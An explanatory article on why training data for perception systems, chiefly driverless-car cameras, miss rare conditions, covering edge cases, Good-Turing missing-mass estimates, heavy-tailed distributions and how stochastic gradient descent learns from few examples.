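# Why training data is incomplete for rare conditions, and whether more data can close the gap

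## What it means for training data to be incomplete

Learned perception uses a model fitted to examples to turn sensor input, such as camera images, into a description of the world. Driverless cars detect pedestrians this way, and other software uses the same method to read medical scans or sort photographs. All of these models depend on a finite set of examples, but the world keeps producing situations that appear in that set only a few times or not at all, such as fog at night, a new kind of vehicle, or a disease that a hospital sees once in ten years. Engineers disagree about how far collecting more data can solve this problem. Much of the evidence comes from driving, where the failures happen on public roads.

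### The sample and the distribution behind it

Suppose a car has a camera system whose only task is to recognise people on the road. Its developers drive around recording images, and annotators mark the people in each one. The marked images form the training sample. The data distribution is the set of probabilities with which different scenes occur where the developers record, or later where customers drive. A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk has some probability, and a child on a kick scooter has a smaller one. Nobody can look these probabilities up. The learner has only the training sample to learn from, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David call its "snapshot of the world" in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

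The textbook defines two kinds of error. The training error of a model h is the share of the m examples in the sample that it gets wrong:

L_S(h) = (number of examples i with h(x_i) ≠ y_i) / m

Here x_i is an image and y_i is its label. The true error is the probability that the model gets a fresh image wrong, when chance draws that image from the distribution D and f(x) is the correct answer:

L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D

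Developers can calculate only the first of these directly. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, step by step, so that the average error over the sample falls. (In practice the procedure lowers a smooth substitute for the error count, because a raw count gives no hint about which small adjustment would help.)

A low training error doesn't show that a model will work on new inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with a learner who tastes papayas on a new island and wants to predict which others will be tasty. The learner could use a rule that stores the result for every papaya already tasted and answers "not tasty" for all others. This rule has a training error of zero, but if half the island's papayas are tasty, its true error is one half. A camera that worked this way would recognise only the people in its sample. This failure is called overfitting. Its opposite,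 generalisation, is correct performance on inputs that were not in the sample. Developers estimate it by holding back some images from training and testing the model on those.

The standard theory also assumes that every training example is drawn independently from the same distribution that the model will face in use. Under that assumption, a larger sample is likely to reflect the distribution more accurately. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that even then, a finite sample that represents the distribution faithfully can miss some of its fine details. A rare condition, meaning a kind of situation or a combination of features with a very low probability, is one such detail. When developers record data in one set of places or weather conditions and customers drive in another, the assumption fails, and missing fine details is no longer the only possible problem.

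### Why a condition can be missing

Suppose the camera system fails to detect someone, and the developers search the sample for similar images and find none. There are three possible reasons, and it matters which one applies.

The condition may simply have been too rare to turn up. A person crawling across a road at night belongs to the distribution the developers were recording, but no such person happened to pass the camera. Arithmetic shows what more data does about this sampling gap. If a condition has probability p and the sample holds n independent images, the expected number of examples is n × p. With p at one in ten million and n at one million, that is 0.1 examples. Ten times as much recording brings the expected number to 1, which is an improvement, though an expensive one. (How much probability all such unseen conditions hold between them is a separate matter, and statisticians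 have tools for estimating it.)

Developers may also have left the condition out deliberately. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, describe a widely known collection of street images from 50 cities, mostly German. They recorded in spring, summer and autumn and "deliberately did not record" in heavy rain or snow, because they believed such weather needs specialised techniques and datasets. They also defined 30 classes of object but dropped the rarest from the benchmark, leaving 19. These were reasonable decisions for a research dataset. But if the collection rules out a condition, p is zero for that condition, so n × p is zero however large n becomes.

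An exclusion of this kind can have unplanned effects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. He adds that the developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. Leaving out those conditions had also left out people dressed this way, presumably without anyone intending it.

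A written specification can also exclude cases from the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a camera-based emergency braking system, requires every training and test sample containing pedestrians to include only one. This rule excludes images of two people walking side by side, which is common on pavements.

Closing an exclusion gap requires different data. *ACDC* (2021) presents a dataset of driving scenes deliberately recorded in Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, together with the same scenes in normal conditions. Each recording includes only one adverse condition to keep the categories clean for comparison, so the foggy drives took place by day and without rain or snow. The dataset therefore has no foggy nights, which shows how a collection made to fill one gap can leave another where two conditions combine.

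Newer models still have this problem. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports a trial of Alpamayo 1.5, a recent driving model that plans a path directly from sensor input, on bad-weather recordings from Northern Europe and driving data from India. The model had no extra training on either dataset and made reasoning errors on both. The trial was preliminary, and fog degrades any camera image, so missing data may not be the only cause of the errors.

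Training data can also be incomplete because the condition did not exist when the developers were recording. Electric scooters are the clearest example on the road. Rasch and Pai (2026) point out in *MicroVision* that existing open image datasets often omit e-scooters or label their riders simply as "person". The distinction matters for driving because an e-scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from a distance but move at the speed of a cyclist. Collecting more street images before e-scooters appeared would not have helped. Once something new is on the streets, new recordings do help, and it becomes an ordinary rare condition that grows less rare as it spreads. However, there is always a delay before the data includes it, and the world keeps changing after each round of collection.

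The dataset Rasch and Pai built as a remedy contains over 5,000 marked e-scooter riders, recorded over a full year in Gothenburg. It leaves out mopeds and large cargo cycles because these appeared too seldom and would have unbalanced the data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) calls a dataset balanced when the features it includes are suitably distributed, for instance with similar numbers of examples per class. A dataset is complete when it has suitable distributions and combinations of features for the domain in which the system is meant to work. In driving, engineers call the stated limits of that domain (places, roads, weather, speeds) the operational design domain. Checking completeness requires comparing the dataset with this domain, whereas checking balance requires only the dataset. Leaving out the cargo cycles made the Gothenburg data better balanced but less complete.

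So of these gaps, more data of the same kind reduces only the one that comes from rarity.

### Edge cases

Koopman sorts missing conditions differently, by where they lie relative to the data developers have. He draws training data as points on a plane, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. Point A falls between the clusters. It might represent a damp road after rain, which a model with no examples of damp roads may arbitrarily treat as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far outside both clusters. It might represent a frozen or flooded road, and the training data may offer no basis for any response to it. Both points are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything the training distribution would produce. The usual advice for both is to collect the missing data.

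Koopman's third kind of point is awkward because it does belong to the distribution. Dry pavement is sometimes slippery, for example where someone has spilled oil or sand. He compares this to studying a lottery by buying tickets. A million Powerball tickets will probably include no prize of a million dollars or more. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million tickets have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Someone who knew the lottery only from those tickets could reasonably conclude that it has no grand prize. Koopman argues that severe crashes are also very rare per mile, but matter most.

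He acknowledges that the picture is a simplification, since real sensor data have far more than two dimensions. Many of his examples also involve only ordinary objects in ordinary places, although the picture makes novelty look like a matter of strange ones. A stop sign on a fixed pole means stop and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, it means stop and stay stopped until the worker turns it. Any respectable dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may well lack this combination.

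Koopman therefore defines an edge case as something that the training data under-represent or lack. It can be a rare object, a rare event, a rare combination of common things, or a common thing missing from the recordings, such as winter coats in a dataset recorded in summer. In everyday usage, the term depends on how common something is in the world. Tech Brew (2026), a trade publication, writes that many robotaxi mishaps, such as the trouble that Waymo's driverless taxis have had with school buses, "aren't even classified as edge cases because they're relatively common". Under Koopman's definition, school buses are an edge case for any system whose training data include too few of them, even if they are common on the street.

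Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) formalise a similar position in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They define a corner case as a new input x with label y for which P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the empirical distribution of the training data. They distinguish unfamiliar objects in an otherwise familiar scene from changes, such as fog, that affect the whole image. They tie the definition to the data partly because an older taxonomy lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though some automated driving systems on sale operate only in traffic jams. Under their definition, a condition stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. Koopman, however, notes that retraining on an edge case sometimes fails to fix the system's behaviour.

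He also claims, less convincingly, that unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it has met an edge case. This turns a useful definition into an explanation of every error, and would lead people to blame a lack of data before investigating. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) describes failures that may have other causes. Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 car models at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road in the dark and under added lighting. When the mannequin wore reflective strips of the kind that make people more visible to human drivers, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down. The Subaru Forester braked to a stop in all but one trial across every combination of clothing and lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that inadequate hardware or brittle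 detection algorithms explain the Honda and Mazda results. Missing examples could have played a part, as in the yellow-clothing failure, but outsiders can't tell without access to the makers' training data.

### Frequency times error

The average error that training lowers has a simple structure. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, write it as a sum over conditions z:

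R = Σ p(z) × r(z)

Here p(z) is how often condition z occurs and r(z) is the model's average error when it does. A condition can have a very high error and still add almost nothing to R if it is rare enough.

Suppose a condition occurs once in every million encounters the camera system has with people, and the system fails every time. Then p(z) is 0.000001 and r(z) is 1, so the condition adds 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. If one encounter in twenty happens at night, and developers cut the share of people missed at night from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the average error falls by 0.0025 percentage points, which is 25 times the gain from eliminating the rare failure. Developers trying to lower the average error would therefore work on the night images, and the training procedure, which also reduces average error, would favor the same improvement.

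In a fleet that has a million encounters a day, the rare failure happens about once a day. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* reports that more than 8 million vehicles upload data to the company daily, so one encounter a day for every eight of those vehicles would be enough to reach a million.

The usual accuracy targets do not rule this out. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that many carmakers have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. If 99.997% is a share of encounters, it allows 30 failures in a million, and a system could meet it while failing our rare condition every time. The guarantees in *Understanding Machine Learning* have the same limit. In the simplest case, the learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is perfect. With at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples, the true error of the chosen rule is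 at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule can still fail every time on any condition whose probability is below ε without violating that bound.

One such condition might be tolerable, but there may be very many. A thousand conditions, each with a probability of one in a million and each failed every time, add 0.1 percentage points to the average error and cause about a thousand failures a day in the same fleet. A distribution has a heavy tail, also called a long tail, when its rare conditions are together too probable to ignore, and Koopman expects open roads to be like this. The sum also counts every error equally, although missing a person in the car's path is far worse than missing one on the far pavement. A measure of safety would multiply each term by the harm the error does, which would give some very rare conditions a large weight.

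However, a rare condition can still have a low r(z), as results from Xia and colleagues show. They trained a navigation model on videos of people walking through 30 cities, then scored a separate set of episodes for rarity and for the size of the model's error. Of the rare episodes, 14.48% were hard, meaning that the model's error was large, compared with 4.92% of all episodes. Rare episodes were therefore about three times as likely as average to be hard, but the model coped with most of them, and only 24.18% of the hard episodes were rare. These percentages come from pedestrian videos and one way of scoring rarity, so they should not be carried over to cars.

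*M4World* (2026), which presents a driving simulator, describes an industry that collects thousands of hours of driving a day and whose models keep improving on common cases but still struggle with rare ones. Mobileye also expects diminishing returns from simply collecting more data, though it has its own tools for targeted training to promote. Koopman writes that companies once hoped to capture every edge case with enough data and have since found that there are too many. In his view, the safety question has always been whether developers can catch enough of them for people to accept the risk from the rest.

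Adding examples of a rare condition to the sample can shrink its term in the sum, and so can using a model that handles the condition correctly without them. The open questions are whether more data can make the remaining error acceptably small when each failure is weighted by its harm, and whether that requires covering every condition.

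## How much of the world a random sample misses

The expected number of examples in a sample is an average, so when it is 1, a particular sample may contain two or three examples, or none.

### One rare condition

A single image lacks a condition of probability p with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent images all lack it is

(1 − p)^n

If a condition appears in one in a million images, a random sample of one million images has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Developers need about three million images for a 95% chance of getting at least one example, and 100 million to get about 100 examples.

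These figures assume independent images, but video frames are far from independent. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 200 images of a 20-second scene. A million such images cover only 5,000 scenes, so they have a 99.5% chance of missing a condition that occurs in one scene in a million. The n in the formula should therefore count separate scenes rather than frames.

### Estimating what is missing

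Developers rarely know p for a particular rare condition, and they have no complete list of conditions to look up. Statisticians get around this by asking about all the absent conditions together. The missing mass is the total probability of every condition, or type, that does not occur in the sample at all. It is also the chance that the next image will show a type the sample lacks. If type k has probability p_k, the expected missing mass after n images is

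E[M_n] = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^n

In the earlier fleet example, each of the thousand conditions has a probability of one in a million. A million images would miss about 368 of them, and those 368 would account for about 0.037% of encounters. But this calculation uses the conditions' probabilities, which developers don't know.

In the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type, without knowing how common each type is. For example, a sample of ten images might show six cars, two cyclists, one bus and one horse. If a car or a cyclist is removed, its type still appears among the other nine images. If the bus or the horse is removed, its type doesn't, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other nine. This is true of two of the ten images, which suggests that an image drawn after nine others has about a 20%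 chance of showing a new type.

The algebra gives the same result for any sample size. Type k occurs exactly once in n images with probability n × p_k × (1 − p_k)^(n−1), because any of the n images could be the one that shows it. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types that occur once, and dividing by n gives

E[(types seen exactly once) / n] = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^(n−1) = E[M_(n−1)]

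The right-hand side is the expected missing mass of a sample with one fewer image, a negligible difference when the sample is large. So the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If a million independent images include 2,000 types that occur once, the estimate is 0.2%. A fleet with a million encounters a day would then have about 2,000 a day with types missing from the sample.

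The estimate gives a total without identifying any of the missing types. It also covers only the distribution that the developers sampled, so an estimate for Cityscapes would leave out heavy snow. If developers count video frames instead of encounters, even a type that they met once appears in dozens of images, and the estimate drops towards zero although they have met no more types.

### How accurate the estimate is

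Good showed that the estimate is nearly unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is almost exactly right. Developers have only one sample, so they also need to know how far off their estimate could be. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved a confidence interval that contains the true missing mass with high probability. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the worst possible distribution and a sample of size n, the mean squared error of Good-Turing lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. The square roots of these figures give the typical worst-case error, which for a million images is about 0.08 percentage points with Good-Turing and at least 0.05 with any other method.

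An error of that size hardly matters when the missing mass is 5%, but it matters a great deal to a carmaker with a target of 99.997%. That target leaves only 0.003 percentage points for failures, and reducing the worst-case error of the Good-Turing estimator to that level would take almost 700 million independent images.

A better estimate would have an error that is small relative to the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution. Their proof starts with outcomes whose probabilities halve each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). They split each outcome after the first into a pair, with a quarter of its probability in one part and three quarters in the other, and either part can come first. Suppose a sample contains everything up to the first part of some pair and nothing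 after that. It lacks the second part of that pair and all later outcomes. The later outcomes together are as probable as the whole pair, so the missing mass is 1.75 times the pair's probability if the absent part is the large one and 1.25 times if it is the small one. The sample looks the same either way, so any estimator must give the same answer in both cases, although the true values differ by a factor of 1.4.

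The proven failure is small. At certain sample sizes, which keep recurring however much the data grows, every estimator has more than a one in ten thousand chance of being off by more than one part in ten thousand. The proof may work with larger constants, as there was no serious attempt to find the largest. The failure also depends on a light tail, meaning the probabilities of successive types fall very quickly. In that case only a few types at a time are rare enough to occur just once, so their number is small and erratic.

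When a distribution has a heavy tail, thousands of types may occur once in a sample, and chance variation in the number of such types largely averages out. Mossel and Ohannessian cite earlier proofs that Good-Turing becomes accurate in relative terms when the tail follows a power law. Good-Turing therefore works best on the distributions where the missing mass is hardest to reduce.

### Forecasting new types

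Developers who are deciding whether to keep recording also want to know how many new types another round would find. Ecologists faced this question first. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, work through the answer using a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956:

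118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The alternating signs look odd but have a simple origin. Suppose Corbet could expect to catch λ butterflies of some species in two years. The chance that he catches none in the first two years and at least one in the next two is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). Written as a series, this becomes

e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

The first term is the chance of catching the species exactly once in two years, the second is the chance of catching it exactly twice, and so on. Summing over all species gives the expected number of new ones, which is the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on. Corbet's table gives an estimate of each of these numbers.

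The formula works well when the second round is no larger than the first. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that for such forecasts no method can beat the formula's worst-case error by more than a factor of two. For a second round t times the size of the first, the formula multiplies the i-th term by t^i, so when t is above 1 the later terms dominate the sum. If Corbet had asked about four more years instead of two, the formula would have used his table of 435 species to forecast 8,388 new ones.

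Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the formula by cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over many such cuts, so that overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. On their error scale, ignoring the data and always guessing that half of the new examples will be new types scores at worst 0.25. Their method's worst-case error is at most a constant times n^(−1/t), where n is the number of examples in the first round and t is the size of the second round relative to the first. Leaving the constant aside, a million examples give an error of about 0.001 for a second round twice as large and 0.06 for one five times as large. For one 14 times as large, the bound is 0.37, so it no longer guarantees a better result than the guess.

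They also prove that no method can extend the range of reliable forecasts beyond a multiple of log n in the worst case. Going from a million examples to a billion raises the natural logarithm only from about 14 to 21. A developer with a million images can therefore forecast what the next few million will add, but the data alone can't support a forecast for the next billion. A longer forecast requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) studies populations whose tails roughly follow a power law. The same assumption leads to a simple rule for how quickly the missing mass falls.

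### How fast a heavy tail shrinks

If the world contained only the thousand conditions from the fleet example, more data would soon cover them all. A sample of one million images has a 37% chance of missing any given condition. That chance falls to 5% with three million images and to less than 0.01% with ten million. The missing mass falls exponentially because the number of conditions is finite and they are all equally likely.

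Now suppose the list of conditions is infinite and the k-th most common condition has a probability proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail. Three steps give the rate at which the missing mass falls.

1. A sample of n images usually contains the conditions whose probability is well above 1/n and usually misses those well below it. It therefore covers roughly the first K conditions, where K^(−a) is about 1/n. That makes K proportional to n^(1/a).
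2. The conditions beyond K have a total probability proportional to K^(−(a−1)), which comes from adding up k^(−a) over all the remaining ranks.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives a missing mass proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a).

Hutter (2021) derived this rule in *Learning Curve Theory* for a learner that memorises every type it has seen and fails on all others, so its expected error is exactly the expected missing mass. He writes the exponent as α/(1+α), where his α is a − 1. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) reach the same exponent in *Effective Frontiers*, as part of a broader theory of how error depends on data, model size and computation. They call the boundary K the effective frontier. The third column of the table below uses the constants from Hutter's version of the model.

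| a | Exponent (a−1)/a | Missing mass after a million examples | Data needed to cut the missing mass tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.09% | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.1% | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 7.6% | 100,000 times as much |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 34% | 10^11 times as much |

A hundredfold increase in data is expensive but conceivable. The last row would require a developer who starts with a million images to collect 10^17. Eight million cars, roughly the number that upload data to Mobileye, would need about 400 years to collect that many if each recorded one independent image every second, day and night.

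As a sample grows, the number of types seen only once can rise even while the missing mass shrinks. If a is 1.5, expanding the sample of a million images with 2,000 types seen once to ten million images would cut the missing mass from 0.2% to about 0.09%. The number of types seen once would still rise to over 9,000, which is about 0.09% of ten million. A team that finds more strange cases as its fleet grows may therefore still be reducing the missing mass.

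Zou and colleagues show that the exponent stays the same if a model needs m examples of a type instead of one. Requiring 100 examples multiplies the data needed by about 100, whatever level of coverage the developers aim for. They also derive a slower rate for how error falls with the number of training steps, which depends on the training method as well as the tail. Their experiments match the predicted exponents closely, but the data were synthetic, with 1,000 types whose frequencies the researchers had set to follow a power law. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but don't show that the frequencies of conditions on real roads follow a power law.

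Hutter tested real data by taking the first 20,469 words of a book and treating each distinct word as a type. More than half of the distinct words occurred only once, and a power law described the fall in error reasonably well for moderate samples. For larger samples, the error fell faster than the power law because the text contains a finite number of words and the rarest eventually turn up. The number of driving conditions may also be finite, but this matters in practice only if a fleet could come close to encountering all of them.

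### Counts from real driving data

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) counted rare things in 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets. It covered 90 classes that seldom appear in driving images, including wheelchairs, horses, firefighters, fallen-open car boots and snow. Human annotators went through every image, with no automatic filter preselecting promising ones. They marked 513,265 objects and scenes over eight months, spending more than a minute per image on average.

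Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation, or less than 0.08%. Some appear in fewer than 50, or at most about one image in 7,000. Other datasets make rare classes look more common because their makers selected scenes for rarity. Embacher and colleagues found that their classes were often ten times rarer than those in CODA, one such collection of unusual road scenes.

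The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how many of the 90 classes it contains. WildDash2 has 80 in about 5,000 images, and BDD100K has the same number in 100,000. The 80,314 images from nuScenes contain only 56. Chance can't easily explain the nuScenes figure. A class that occurs in 50 of the 344,966 images should be missing from a random 80,000 only about once in 100,000 tries, yet nuScenes lacks 34 classes. Part of the explanation must be repetition, since Embacher and colleagues left out the side cameras of nuScenes to reduce it. The rest is probably where and how the developers recorded. Some classes, such as Euro pallets, are regional.

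*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of difficult driving scenes for testing models that plan a path directly from camera input. In one set of driving logs covering 6,391,012 miles, an automated search for situations such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road returned 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The released dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

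The 0.03% figure may be too low. The search relied on labels assigned by Waymo's software and on rules for 11 categories of scene. Reviewers could discard ordinary scenes that the search returned by mistake, but they never saw the rare scenes it missed. The search was most likely to miss objects that the software failed to recognise, which are also the ones a developer would most like to find.

Both projects measure how little data there is on rare things that people already knew to look for, so neither figure is a missing mass. To estimate that, a developer would need to sort every encounter in a random sample into types, including types nobody had listed in advance, and count the types that occur once. At the pace of the SearchAD annotators, checking a million images for just the 90 known classes would take more than 16,000 hours.

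### What counts as a type

The theory's weakest point is also that its estimate depends on how finely encounters are sorted into types. SearchAD has a single class for people with sticks or crutches, which includes hikers, people with injuries and blind people with canes. Splitting it into three would produce rarer types and more types seen only once. No two images are identical, so each could be treated as its own type, and the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass would then be 100%. The estimate would be zero if "street scene" were the only type.

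Moderate changes have less effect. If every type is split into two equally likely halves, a sample of n images misses as much probability as a sample of n/2 did before the split. With a at 1.5, the missing mass rises by about 26%, and the exponent doesn't change. The split therefore affects the amount of missing mass more than the rate at which it falls as the sample grows, as long as common and rare things are divided equally finely. A scheme that groups all ordinary cars together but distinguishes six kinds of trailer would make the tail look heavier than one that treats both alike.

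For learned perception, the sensible rule would put two scenes in the same type if a model that handles one also handles the other. But the resulting types depend on the model and can change as it learns from more data. Hutter's theory requires a division fixed in advance, though he considers it more plausible that the right division changes with the size of the sample.

The formulas also treat types as unrelated. In Hutter's model, a thousand images of people on crutches do not help with recognizing someone who uses a cane. He calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason why error falls as a power of the amount of data. Zou and colleagues likewise assume that a task consists of independent patterns. Real types also often occur together, as when a construction worker and a loose stop sign appear in the same image. *The Unseen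 Species Problem Revisited* allows for this in forecasts by adding a separate error term for the dependence between types.

If rare types share structure with common ones, a model can get them right without having seen them, so the missing mass overstates its error. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data in which a hidden hierarchy of rules generates every example. On this data, the error follows an S-shaped curve, dropping steeply once the sample is large enough to reveal the shared rules. The missing mass can also understate error, because it counts a type as covered after a single example, when a trained model may still fail on the next one.

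## What training makes of a handful of rare examples

How much a model learns from a single image of a person on crutches depends on the training procedure and the other images in the sample.

### One update at a time

Most training programs use some version of stochastic gradient descent, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of examples at random from the training sample.
2. Run the model on each example and calculate its loss, the smooth substitute for the error count.
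3. Calculate the gradient. For each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, this gives the rate at which the batch's average loss would change if that number rose.
4. Move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each update therefore uses only the examples just drawn. Suppose one image in a sample of a million shows crutches, and each batch holds 256 images. A full pass takes about 3,900 updates. The crutches image contributes to one of them, as one of the 256 gradients averaged. After 90 passes, it has contributed to 90 updates out of about 350,000.

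All the other updates also change the parameters that the model uses for people on crutches. They can help, because most of what identifies a person is the same with or without crutches, but they can also undo part of what the model learned from the rare image. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) analyses a classifier with one rare class. Every batch changes the classifier's parameters, but only the rare-class examples carry information about what sets that class apart.

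Rare images can gain influence during training because an example's gradient shrinks as the model gets better at it. Once the model recognises ordinary pedestrians with confidence, their images barely change it, and the images it still gets wrong make up more of each update. This happens only if the gradients from common examples do become small.

### Signal and noise

A driver behind a slow lorry can safely overtake or stay back, but a recording shows only the choice the driver made. Each new recording therefore pushes a model towards one option, even if the model already gives both their correct probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that these pushes outweigh the effect of examples from rare conditions. Both work at Mobileye, and Shalev-Shwartz also co-wrote *Understanding Machine Learning*.

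The analysis uses an artificial dataset in which one common type of example has a probability of 0.9 and many rare types share the remaining 0.1. The common type has two correct labels, and the data show one of them, chosen by a coin flip. Each rare type has a single fixed label. Each of the T training steps uses one randomly drawn example. To handle a rare type of probability p, the model must move its parameters in one particular direction.

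1. The rare type appears about p × T times, and each appearance moves the model the same way. The signal therefore grows as pT.
2. The common examples push at random. Their pushes partly cancel, leaving a total that grows as √T. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random push lies along any one direction, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
3. The ratio of signal to noise is pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).
4. The model learns the rare type reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes roughly T = 1/(d × p²) steps.

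If d is 1,000, a type with a probability of one in a million needs about a billion steps, during which it appears about 1,000 times. A type ten times rarer needs 100 times as many steps.

A heavy tail turns this into a rate for the total error. A sample of T examples covers the types whose probability is above about 1/T, but by this argument the model learns only those above about 1/√(dT). If the k-th most common type has a probability proportional to k^(−a), the probability of everything the model hasn't learned falls as

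T^(−(a−1)/(2a))

This exponent is half the one for coverage alone. When a = 1.25, it is 0.1 instead of 0.2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 10 billion times as much data instead of 100,000 times.

### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation applies to a network with one layer of units between input and output, trained one example at a time with no extra weight on rare examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that larger batches behave similarly, and conjecture that noise would compound across the layers of a deep network and make the problem worse. Their essay reports no experiments testing either claim.

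The labels of the rare types may be arbitrary, even random, so learning one type reveals nothing about the next. Real rare conditions have more in common, so a network that has learned to detect people with canes should need fewer examples to learn to detect people with crutches. Depth could make it easier to reuse what was learned from one condition on another, which would count against the conjecture.

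The noise in this argument comes from ambiguous labels on common examples. Such ambiguity is common when a model copies human drivers, but much less so in perception, where an image either contains a pedestrian or doesn't. Annotators make mistakes and some images are unclear, but a model that detects ordinary pedestrians well should get only small gradients from most images of them. The argument is therefore stronger against systems that learn to drive directly from camera input than against the camera system in our example.

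The slower rate applies only to types rarer than 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For more common types, the formula gives fewer steps than it takes to meet the type once, so the noise adds no steps. If d is a million, a one-in-a-million type needs only about a million steps, the same as for coverage. Nobody has shown what value of d would suit a large driving network.

The noise from common examples may also stop during training, although the estimate of the noise assumes that it continues throughout. In the solution that the essay constructs, the units that handle rare types stay off when a common example appears. An example that leaves a unit off does not update it, so common examples would no longer disturb these units.

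Heavy tails and noisy labels don't always halve the exponent. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model whose inputs combine a few features with power-law frequencies. When every label is noisy and a is above 2, their bound on the average squared error still falls at the coverage rate, apart from logarithmic factors. This shows that the Mobileye result depends on the type of model and how it trains, but doesn't refute it, because their model is simpler and trains on the whole sample at once.

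Progress on rare classes also depends on the update rule used in training. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that plain stochastic gradient descent learns rare classes slowly, including in image datasets modified to have a heavy tail. Adam, a popular alternative that rescales the step for each parameter, did consistently better. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon, a newer method, learned rare groups of artificial facts almost completely within 5,000 steps, while Adam still showed a gap between common and rare groups. These results are mostly about how fast a model learns from the rare examples it has, but they suggest that an exponent for one method may not apply to others.

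### From an exponent to 10^40

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use an exponent of 0.1 to estimate how much data safe driving would need. Cutting the error from 10^(−2) to 10^(−4) is a hundredfold improvement, so it takes 100^10, or 10^20, times as much data. In a companion essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they estimate that reaching 10^(−6) would take 10^40 times as much data and as many parameters. A developer who starts with a million images would need 10^26 images to meet the smaller estimate.

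The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent has weak support. They attribute it to scaling laws for language models, which describe how a model's loss falls as data grows. That loss measures how much probability the model gives to the next piece of text, and no rule converts it into the share of driving situations that a car gets wrong. The theory gives 0.1 only if a is 1.25, which they chose to illustrate a heavy tail and didn't measure on roads. If a were 2, the theoretical exponent would be 0.25, and the hundredfold improvement would take 100 million times as much data. That is a trillion times less than 10^20, but still far out of reach for most developers.

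The extrapolation also assumes the same curve continues for 20 or 40 powers of ten, though Hutter's word counts stopped following a power law within a single book. No developer would spend 10^20 times the budget on more of the same recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list several practices that already improve the signal, including pretrained networks, extra training tasks and searches of fleet data for rare events.

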